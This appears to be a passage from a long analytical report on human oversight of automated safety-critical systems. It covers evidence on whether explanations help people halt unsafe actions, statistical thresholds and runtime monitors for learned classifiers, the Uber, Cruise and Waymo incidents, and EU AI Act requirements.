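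Evidence on image explanations is mixed. In the study that Hatherley and colleagues cited, radiologists overruled wrong predictions more often when they had saliency maps. However, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when they also had saliency maps, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

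### Asking doctors whether they would stop the machine

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that came closer to measuring a decision to halt. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, with four kinds of explanation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The researchers asked each doctor whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were going to give it automatically.

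The doctors would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92 per cent for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. The doctors could distinguish safe from unsafe recommendations, but Festor and colleagues showed explanations in every trial, so there is no way to tell from these trials whether the doctors would have done worse without them.

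The doctors also had no time pressure, and a third of the advice they saw was unsafe. On a real ward the share would presumably be far lower. If 10 in every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped the same proportions as in the experiment, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe treatments and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so 97 per cent of the stops would be unnecessary. Some of those stops would reflect honest disagreement, since doctors in the experiment chose widely different doses for the same patient. A hospital might accept this if each stop only meant that a colleague took a second look, but a shuttle that braked at 29 per cent of clear crossings would be useless.

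Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for nineteen of the doctors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the increase came from looking at the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, a difference that was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more. A hospital that chose explanations by surveying users could therefore pick ones that doctors like but seldom consult.

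The doctors took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. An operator of a moving vehicle does not have that long.

### The time it takes to read

At 10 m/s, the shuttle covers 20 m while its operator spends two seconds reading an explanation. Allow her one more second to decide and press the button, and the distances add up as follows, with the braking figures used earlier:

| Stage | Time | Distance |
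|---|---|---|
| Reading the explanation | 2.0 s | 20.0 m |
| Deciding and pressing the button | 1.0 s | 10.0 m |
| Delay before the brakes bite | 0.5 s | 5.0 m |
| Braking at 3 m/s² | 3.3 s | 16.7 m |
| Allowance for sensing error | – | 3.0 m |
| Total | | 54.7 m |

The shuttle has a clear stretch of 30 m. Even if the operator pressed the button the instant she finished reading, and the sensors were perfectly accurate, only 5 m would remain when the brakes took hold. The shuttle would reach the end of the stretch at √(10² − 2 × 3 × 5) ≈ 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h.

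The operating company could make time for her by running the shuttle more slowly. If she needs three seconds in all, the highest safe speed v must satisfy

3v + 0.5v + v²/6 + 3 = 30

which gives 6 m/s (22 km/h). The automatic monitor, which does not have to read anything, permits about 11.3 m/s on the same road. Waiting for a person to read an explanation would cost the shuttle nearly half its speed.

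At four words a second, the operator would read only eight words in two seconds. The step-by-step explanations in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment averaged 189 words, which would take her 47 seconds to read. The shuttle would travel 470 m in that time.

A shorter explanation may still mislead an operator. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that, under time pressure, explanations can anchor operators to the model's account of the problem and make them worse at detecting the model's errors. An operator who reads "crossing clear, kerb and stripes visible" may look for the kerb and stripes and miss a man in a pale coat.

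### Drivers in a simulator

Pictures are quicker to take in than sentences. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) projected pictures onto the windscreen view of a driving simulator. Their 48 drivers had to supervise a car that steered itself. Each driver went through six "silent failures", in which the car missed a hazard or planned a path into it and gave no warning. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car.

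A quarter of the drivers had no display. Another quarter saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path as a green line, and the rest saw both. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it, or the green line ran straight through it. Drivers had about ten seconds to respond after the hazard, or a clue to it such as a parked car, came into view.

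Drivers took over in about 85 per cent of the failures, and the displays had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect link through awareness. Drivers with a display reported better awareness of the situation, and drivers who reported better awareness took over more often. But the drivers reported their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had turned out, so a driver who had just avoided a pedestrian may have remembered being more alert than he was.

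The two displays that included the planned path had a clearer effect on trust, raising it by 16 and 21 points compared with no display, on a scale where scores ran from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to deal with a hazard. Light and visibility mattered more for takeovers. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night and 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was hidden at first.

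Unlike the doctors, these drivers did brake or steer, but the simulator paused as soon as they did and treated the collision as avoided. On average they acted 1.1 seconds before impact. At 10 m/s, the shuttle would cover 11 m in that time, about half the 21.7 m it needs to stop. Wang and colleagues analysed how often and how early drivers took over in failures, so their results do not show whether the displays also made drivers brake unnecessarily.

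Other driving research examines either explanations or intervention, but not both. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), drivers had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to take over, a realistic timescale for the shuttle, but the experiment did not compare explanations. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), the car sometimes gave false explanations, such as announcing that it was merging right because of a cyclist when it was slowing down for a pedestrian. Participants watched on video and could not stop the car.

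### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety operator was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data in its 2019 report.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
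| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification switches between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown" |
| 1.2 s | The software finds that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second pause |
| 0.2 s | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes hold of the steering |

Uber had added the pause because its engineers worried about false alarms. It gave the software time to confirm a hazard and the operator time to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision when the pause ended, the software was designed only to sound the alert and slow the car gently. The operator was responsible for any emergency braking. When the alert sounded, the car was travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h) and was less than 4 m from Herzberg.

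The operator had been looking down at her phone. The Safety Board named her inattention in its finding of probable cause, along with Uber's inadequate safety procedures, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car's only alert came a fifth of a second before impact, so the design depended on the operator's constant attention.

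An explanation of the car's behaviour would have helped little. For more than four seconds, an accurate one would have been a series of changing labels that never included "pedestrian". The changes might have alarmed an expert watching the display, but someone who looked up from it would have seen a woman with a bicycle. Investigators, who had months to study the same labels, learned a great deal from them.

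### Decisions that allow minutes or hours

Supporters of explanation can fairly reply that a vehicle about to hit someone is their worst case, and that many safety-critical decisions are much slower. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe three such fields with the organisations that run them: power grids, railways and air traffic management. A railway controller may have minutes to respond to an accident and up to a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction. Air traffic supervisors decide up to one or two hours ahead how to divide the airspace among controllers, although an emergency or a sudden illness may leave them only minutes.

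Mussi and colleagues use a measure called the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action takes to have an effect. Suppose an overloaded power line will disconnect in 15 minutes, and bringing in another generator takes nine. The operator then has six minutes to decide. A 189-word explanation would take up 47 seconds, leaving time to run a simulation and ring a colleague. For the shuttle, travelling at 10 m/s with 30 m of clear road, the last time to decide is about half a second away.

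Weaning a patient off a ventilator also leaves enough time to use an explanation. A doctor could wait a minute or two for one of McDermid and colleagues' attribution charts, study it, examine the patient and still decide well within the hour that the prediction covers.

An explanation may not improve a decision even when there is enough time to consider it. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study had as long as they wanted and still let 17 per cent of the unsafe recommendations through. Mussi and colleagues report no experiment on grid, rail or air traffic operators, but they warn that a grid operator who trusts an AI system too much in an emergency might neglect to relieve a congested line, and the failure could cascade into a widespread blackout. They want operators to be able to explore alternatives with the system, because a simple explanation still requires blind trust. On the grid,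 an overloaded line also disconnects automatically under a pre-set criterion if nobody acts.

Experiments with simulated uninhabited vehicles are more encouraging. In one version, described in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 students worked through 150 missions, choosing the better of two vehicles to search an area. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews and meta-analyses in which people used automation more accurately, without taking longer to decide, when they had more information about its goals, reasons and expected results. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, however, extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation from the system, although Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had expected it to be most useful to people without one. These participants chose a vehicle for a mission and did not have to halt one already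 doing something dangerous.

### Explaining the limits before the action

An operator can also learn a system's limits before it starts. Mussi and colleagues distinguish a system's stable workings, which people can study in advance, from its changing state, which they have to follow as it runs. A shuttle operator might learn in training that bright tarmac can cause the classifier to make mistakes. On a sunny afternoon she would then watch the crossing more closely and would not need an explanation in the last three seconds.

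*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) provides the most detailed design for giving explanations in advance. It describes a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear waste store and takes radiation readings among steel drums. A program makes the robot's high-level decisions. It stores current information about the robot's surroundings as logical statements and selects from plans that people wrote beforehand. Neural networks do only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images. All the robot's information passes through one central module, which also contains the component that produces explanations.

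That component can answer two kinds of question. An operator might ask why the robot went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B, and learn that its sensors had reported an obstacle on the way to B. Before the robot moves, an inspector might ask why it can't go to waypoint X. The program then performs a "dry run", evaluating the instruction without carrying it out, and answers that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that explanations should be shorter in an emergency, so that reading them doesn't take time people need to avert the danger.

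The answer the inspector gets is more reliable than a feature attribution because it comes from the same rules and beliefs that the program uses to choose its plans. It reveals a pre-set criterion, the minimum distance from a drum, which somebody still had to choose. The dry run also relies on the robot's map. If the vision software has failed to recognise a drum, the robot's rules may give no reason to avoid X. An inspector can also ask only about the waypoints she thinks of, which is one reason Luckcuck and colleagues also want a program that checks the robot's decision rules mathematically before the robot is used.

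Luckcuck and colleagues present this as a vision for future work and have not yet built it. In an earlier study, they asked 16 people with a stake in the nuclear industry what they would want to know in a set of scenarios. That is a sensible way to decide what the robot should be able to explain, but the study did not test whether such explanations would help anyone stop the robot.

Showing people what a machine is about to do does not guarantee that they will stop it in time either. Wang and colleagues' green line explained the car's action before it happened, and its clearest effect was to make drivers trust the car more.

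The experiments tested doctors who had minutes to decide, students who assigned vehicles to missions, and drivers in a simulator who had about ten seconds to react. None isolates the effect of an explanation on both how often people halt unsafe automatic actions and how often they halt safe ones. Researchers could do so by repeating Festor and colleagues' experiment with the explanations hidden from half the doctors, and then again with a time limit.

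## Whether the conditions can be written and verified for learned systems

If people often cannot stop a machine in time, someone has to write the stopping conditions before it runs. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, posed a dilemma about explanations that is also a problem for this approach.

Robbins, a philosopher, imagines a bank that uses a learned model to decide on loans and wants a reason for each decision. An employee should overrule the model if it rejects an applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, but let the decision stand if it accepts an applicant because she has little debt compared with her savings. But employees can tell good reasons from bad ones only if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable. If it does, Robbins argues, it could write those considerations into an ordinary program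 and do without the learned model.

Pre-set criteria face the same dilemma. If engineers can write down exactly when the shuttle should enter a crossing, they can program it with that rule. If they can't, it is unclear what they would check the learned software against.

### Limiting an action and choosing one

Supporters of pre-set criteria can reply that people often know which actions are unacceptable without knowing which is best. A chess arbiter can reject an illegal move without being able to find a good one. With 30 m of clear road, the stopping-distance rule forbids speeds above about 11.3 m/s and leaves the choice among lower speeds to the learned software, which can balance the timetable against the comfort of standing passengers. The same reply can be made to Robbins's own example, since a bank may know that income and debt matter and height does not, yet still need data on past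 loans to learn how much debt is too much for a given income.

The reply fails when the output is a judgement about what is there. At any moment, "Is anybody on the crossing?" has one right answer, so a rule that caught every wrong answer would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. Diagnosis has the same problem. Robbins discusses a program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or harmless better than dermatologists do. Doctors have rules of thumb about size, colour and shape, but find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like. A clinic could still limit the action by ordering a biopsy of every mole, just as the operator could make the shuttle stop at every crossing, but either rule would make the classifier pointless.

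The stopping-distance rule also depends on a judgement of this kind when a learned component supplies the clear distance.

Robbins would judge such programs by their results. He cites one that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He also notes that the mole program did worse on dark skin. An explanation might not have revealed this, since the program did not use skin colour as a reason for calling a mole malignant. The criterion for a component of this kind therefore has to limit its error rate for each group of people it is used on, as well as overall.

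### Assumptions and guarantees

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives such criteria a general form:

for every i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of all possible inputs, A is a set of assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the system, and M(i) is the learned system's output for input i. G is the guarantee that the output must meet for every input that satisfies the assumptions. The shuttle's assumptions might be daylight, a dry road and a clean camera lens. Its guarantee might be that the score stays below the threshold for proceeding whenever somebody is on the crossing.

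Burton warns that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too superficial. Engineers must define "pedestrian" and specify how far away the system must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. Consecutive misses matter because a camera takes many pictures of the same person. Suppose the classifier misses a pedestrian in one image out of 100. If misses were independent, the chance of missing three images in a row would be one in a million. But a pale coat that hides a man in one image will probably hide him in the next, so the chance of three misses in a row could be close to one in 100.

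This form offers a way out of Robbins's dilemma. Engineers can check the guarantee one case at a time, provided that people looking at an image can agree on whether somebody is on the crossing. They do not have to write the rule for identifying people from pixels that the classifier is supposed to have learned.

They cannot check every case. Even a grey image of only 1,000 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸ forms, and proofs about networks cover only small neighbourhoods of particular images. Burton concludes that engineers can only infer that the condition holds, from evidence about a sample. He therefore replaces "for every input" with a probability:

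P(guarantee holds | assumptions hold) ≥ AC

AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest acceptable probability that the system meets its guarantee. The actual probability depends on how often each kind of scene occurs in service, which nobody knows completely for something as varied as driving. Engineers can measure the proportion of failures in their test cases, but if the tests contain too few of the scenes that cause failures, the measured failure rate will be too low, however many tests there are. Burton describes the step from test results to performance in service as a "leap of faith" that engineers should keep as small as possible.

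### Setting a threshold from data

No evidence supported the operator's rule that the shuttle may proceed when the score exceeds 0.95. Engineers can use standard statistics to provide some.

The engineers first choose a target error rate and a confidence level. For example, they may want to be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 in 1,000 crossings with somebody on them will score above the threshold. They then collect *calibration data*, which are labelled examples that they did not use for training. In this example, the data are scenes from 5,000 occupied crossings. They use only occupied crossings so that the result does not depend on how often crossings are occupied.

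For each candidate threshold, the engineers count the occupied crossings that score above it. They then ask how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000. With n scenes, k errors and a limit of α, that probability is

Σ (from j = 0 to k) [ n! / (j! (n − j)!) ] × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ

At the limit, they would expect five errors in 5,000 scenes. If the number they saw would be very unlikely at that rate, they can conclude that the true rate is lower. Suppose they get these invented results:

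| Threshold | Errors in 5,000 occupied scenes | Probability of so few at the limit | Passes as the only candidate (5%) | Passes as one of five (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 97% | No | No |
| 0.95 | 4 | 44% | No | No |
| 0.97 | 2 | 12% | No | No |
| 0.98 | 1 | 4.0% | Yes | No |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.7% | Yes | Yes |

The system made only four errors at the operator's threshold of 0.95, a rate below 1 in 1,000, but the threshold still fails because four errors would be quite likely even if the true rate were at the limit.

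The last column corrects for trying several thresholds. A threshold that is too lax has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so with five candidates, the chance that at least one bad threshold passes could be as high as 25 per cent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of candidates, which limits each to 1 per cent. Only the 0.99 threshold passes at that level.

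Engineers can avoid this penalty by fixing the order of the tests beforehand. They start with the strictest threshold, work down, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then allow the full 5 per cent chance of error, because the engineers can approve a threshold that is too lax only if the first such threshold they test passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. In the example, 0.99 and 0.98 pass and 0.97 fails, so the engineers can use 0.98, and the shuttle that scored its crossing at 0.97 would have had to brake.

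A stricter threshold also makes the shuttle stop more often when the road is clear. The engineers need a second sample, of empty crossings, to find out how often.

The 95 per cent means that if many teams followed this procedure with fresh data, at most one in twenty would approve a threshold whose error rate was too high. It does not mean that the shuttle is right 95 per cent of the time, and it applies only to the error rate averaged over all occupied crossings. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 scenes show somebody in a wheelchair, and the classifier makes no errors on them. The engineers can then be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate for wheelchair users is below about 3 per cent, which is thirty times the target. Verifying that wheelchair users are protected to the same target would also require about 3,000 scenes that show them.

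The scenes also have to be independent. If the 5,000 images came from 50 short videos, the engineers would have closer to 50 independent cases than 5,000.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Even a perfect test record supports only a limited claim. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need

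0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which takes 2,995 cases. If one error turns up, they need about 4,740. For small rates, the number of error-free cases is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be far too high for a shuttle. A shuttle that met ten occupied crossings an hour would wrongly score one of them "clear" about every 100 hours. Suppose the operator wants fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If failures occur at a constant average rate, showing this by testing alone takes about 30 million hours without a failure. That would take one shuttle 3,400 years of running day and night, or a fleet of 200 running ten hours a day 41 years. Strictly, the engineers would have to start again whenever they retrained the model.

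They can get closer to the operator's limit by combining a classifier with a runtime monitor that catches some of its errors. Burton uses "diagnostic coverage" to mean the proportion of errors that such measures detect. If the classifier is wrong at 1 in 1,000 occupied crossings and the monitor catches 99 per cent of those errors, an error goes undetected at 1 in 100,000 occupied crossings. At ten occupied crossings an hour, that is one undetected error every 10,000 hours, still a thousand times more often than the limit.

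Engineers also need evidence that the monitor catches at least 99 per cent of errors. To be 95 per cent confident of this, they must see it catch 299 errors without missing one. A classifier that errs once in 1,000 occupied crossings would produce that many errors only after about 299,000 occupied crossings. The engineers could stage errors instead, for example by digitally removing people from the camera image, but a monitor that catches staged errors may miss real ones, because rain that makes a person hard to see in the camera image may also make them hard for the lidar to detect.

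Burton therefore wants four kinds of evidence: measured failure rates, tests for particular weaknesses, checks during operation, and changes to the design. He thinks one kind alone will usually not be enough. For many applications, he expects that engineers can make a convincing argument only if they narrow the conditions in which the system runs or accept that it will be available less often. In 2022, he saw no consensus on whether systems based on machine learning could meet the safety requirements of modern automated systems.

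### When the conditions change

A statistical guarantee holds for conditions like those in the calibration data. The classifier does not have to meet anything new for the guarantee to fail. Suppose it makes an error at 1 in 2,000 occupied crossings by day and at 1 in 100 after dark, and that one calibration scene in twenty was dark. Its overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000975

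or just under 1 in 1,000. In winter, half the crossings may be dark. The rate then rises to 0.00525, more than five times the limit, although nobody has changed the classifier, the threshold or the street.

The engineers could prevent this by calibrating separately for day and night, or by restricting the shuttle to daylight. Both fixes depend on someone having anticipated darkness. To catch changes that nobody anticipated, engineers need a monitor that detects when operating conditions no longer match the assumptions.

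The engineers could count errors. At the winter rate, the shuttle would have to meet 570 occupied crossings for them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. At ten occupied crossings an hour, that would take 57 hours of driving, and somebody would have to notice the error.

Another approach is to monitor the inputs. *Out-of-distribution detection* measures how much an input differs from the training data, and the shuttle could slow down or stop when the difference is too great. The detector can react within a fraction of a second, but it causes false alarms. If a camera takes ten images a second and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones, there will be a false alarm about every ten seconds. Unfamiliarity is also only loosely related to error. The classifier may easily recognise a woman in a red coat on a snowy street, even if its training data contained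 no snow, and miss a man in a pale coat on a familiar sunny street.

Burton also lists comparisons with other sensors and plausibility checks, such as whether a pedestrian appears to move faster than a person can. He warns that there may be no effective way to check for some kinds of error during operation, such as missed pedestrians. The model's training and design must then meet stricter requirements.

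Two companies that have run driverless taxis in San Francisco encountered conditions that their stopping rules did not handle. One company's car moved when it should have stayed still. Two years later, a fleet of the other company's cars stood still, although many of them needed to move.

### The Cruise pullover of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove forward with her underneath.

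Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the rule by which part of the driving software decided, after a collision, whether the car should pull over out of traffic or stay where it was. The decision depended on who else was involved, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The rule did not work properly for a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, because the software classified the impact as a side collision and was programmed to pull over after those.

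*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Time from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane about 6.6 m ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 s | The taxi sends its commands to brake and steer |
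| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It begins to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and find the taxi already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | A slipping wheel triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) |

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, but the system as designed could not handle what had happened. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian. The software briefly detected her legs afterwards but did not classify or track them, although a side camera showed them throughout. According to Cruise, a map error also contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane and did not need to pull over. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some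 kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Koopman's main criticism is that the taxi waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, when remote staff were about to connect. He recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote staff, and not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who may be under it. Together these would form an authorisation condition for leaving a safe state. Koopman also advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted.

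A different pre-set criterion limited the harm. The software stopped the taxi because a wheel was slipping, although it had not recognised that a person was trapped. Without this criterion, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m). The criterion worked because it depended only on a simple measurement of the car's own motion.

Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find out when the error could recur. It then changed the software and recalled 950 units. Cruise stated that with the new version, the taxi would have stayed where it was on 2 October. The company planned to install this version in driverless cars before they returned to service. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports that Cruise had ceased business by January 2025, when the agency closed its investigation. There is therefore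 little public evidence of how well the new rule would have worked in regular service.

### The Waymo stoppages of December 2025

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had a more cautious rule. Its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, and in some cases they also request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes these checks, which had worked in smaller power cuts, to "an abundance of caution" during the company's early deployment.

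On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026), its cars had no notable trouble with the unlit traffic lights at first. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation began to rise well above their usual number and answers slowed, leaving some cars waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

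Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that not all of these were at dark traffic lights, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. The city's emergency managers described serious disruption. At a hearing reported by The Voice of San Francisco, the head of their department said that her staff had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, that one staff member had spent 53 minutes on hold, and that city responders had had to move many of the stalled cars. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cars that it knew first responders had moved.

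Each request was reasonable on its own, but the rule failed because so many cars made requests at once. Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants. Suppose, for illustration, that all 70 were on duty, each request took one minute, and all 829 cars were on the road at the same time.

| Driving time between requests | Requests answered per minute | Cars stopped for confirmation | Wait before an assistant responds |
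|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 27 | 27 | None |
| 5 minutes | 70 | 479 | 5.8 minutes |

In the second row, the assistants are working as fast as they can. They release 70 cars a minute and each drives for five minutes, so only 350 are moving at any time. Testing one car at a thousand dark traffic lights would not have revealed this limit, because the length of the queue depends on the other cars.

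Philip Koopman, the engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the taxis' stalling was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have had to release them in a particular order. This would be difficult in a system that treats each car as independent.

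Waymo has changed the rule in two ways. A sudden increase in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner. The alert uses the cars' own requests to detect changed conditions. Waymo gave no figures for how early it would have sounded on 20 December or how often it gives false alarms. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which reduces requests. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director said that cars in that region then don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights at all.

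### Whether explaining failures improves the criteria

In both cases, people changed the rule after they found out why it had failed, which supporters of explanation can fairly cite as evidence for their view. Engineers who knew only that a Cruise taxi had dragged someone would not have known whether to change its brakes, its map or its response to a collision.

However, the investigators learned this from recordings of speeds, images, classifications and commands, not from feature attributions or similar accounts of a model's output. An attribution method might have helped explain why the Cruise software classified the impact as a side collision, but the logged classification was enough to show why the taxi pulled over. At Waymo, an accurate explanation of any single stop would have been that the traffic light was dark and nobody had yet answered the car's request, but the fault was visible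 only in the number of requests across the fleet.

Finding the cause also did not give engineers a verified new rule. Cruise still had to search past data and run simulations to see where else the fault could occur. Robbins describes the same sequence in medicine. If a diagnostic program appeared to rely on a patient's exact eye colour, researchers would have to test whether eye colour predicted the disease. If it did, they could write it into an ordinary program. The explanation would supply a hypothesis, and the tests would justify the criterion. Burton similarly lists saliency maps as a way to study failed cases, but cautions that such methods may not directly measure the properties that lead to failures.

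An explanation also has to reach people who can act on it. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging in those meetings. They played or tried to play a video that showed it, but in three of the meetings connection problems probably stopped officials from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

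Learning from failures may mean that somebody gets hurt first. Some of what went wrong could have been analysed beforehand. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have tracked a pedestrian through such a collision, but Koopman argues that a robotaxi must be able to respond reasonably to most accidents that others cause. Waymo could have estimated the effect of a citywide power cut from the size of its fleet and the number of its assistants.

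Correcting one fault can also create the opposite one. Before the Cruise crash, stalled robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suspects that this encouraged the company to make its cars move out of the way quickly. He recommends that cars wait for a remote assistant after a collision. Waymo's cars waited for remote assistants at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. A car can be required to wait after a collision but not at an unlit signal, since the situations differ, but engineers have to state that difference in the assumptions and test each rule separately.

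Waymo's new rule removes a human check during a blackout, so the company needs evidence that its cars can judge dark intersections on their own. It reports that they successfully crossed more than 7,000 on 20 December. If those crossings were independent and error-free, and no human assistant had helped, Waymo could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 1 in 2,300. But assistants confirmed some of the crossings, and Waymo has not published how many.

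## What laws and regulators require

Cruise and Waymo wrote their own stopping rules and changed them after the rules failed on the street. EU lawmakers and UN regulators require manufacturers to set some limits before a system runs and to make some of its behaviour explainable. They mostly let manufacturers choose the numbers, and the explanation they require depends on who receives it.

### The EU AI Act

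The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, from screening job applicants to protecting power supplies. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

A water company might use a learned system to monitor the pressure in a town's mains and shut down a pump when it predicts a burst. Article 9 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the system's provider to test it before selling it, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The provider might decide that the system may miss no more than one burst in 100. This is a pre-set criterion for releasing the product, but it does not determine the pressure at which the pump must stop.

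The Act requires the provider to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it gives no figure for acceptable risk. Kaas and Habli found that every such threshold depends on a value judgement, and the Act leaves that judgement to the provider.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the water company to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider's instructions to the company must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. They must also describe any features of the system that help explain its output.

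Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also have a stop button or similar control that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't specify a reading or error rate at which anyone must use that control, so a water company, for example, has to set its own. It also has to decide what counts as a safe state, because turning off the pumps would leave a town's fire hydrants without pressure.

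Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. It lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, so a provider may fit a runtime monitor but could also comply in other ways. The Act therefore contains a criterion for releasing a system and a control for stopping it, but no general duty to set a threshold for halting it.

These four articles do not apply directly to aircraft or to road vehicles such as the shuttle. The Act applies to those through each sector's own safety rules.

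The four articles do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems either. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general start date, but an amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties. That regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. According to the National Law Review, systems listed in Annex III, including those for critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems inside products covered by EU product safety law.

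### Who can demand an explanation

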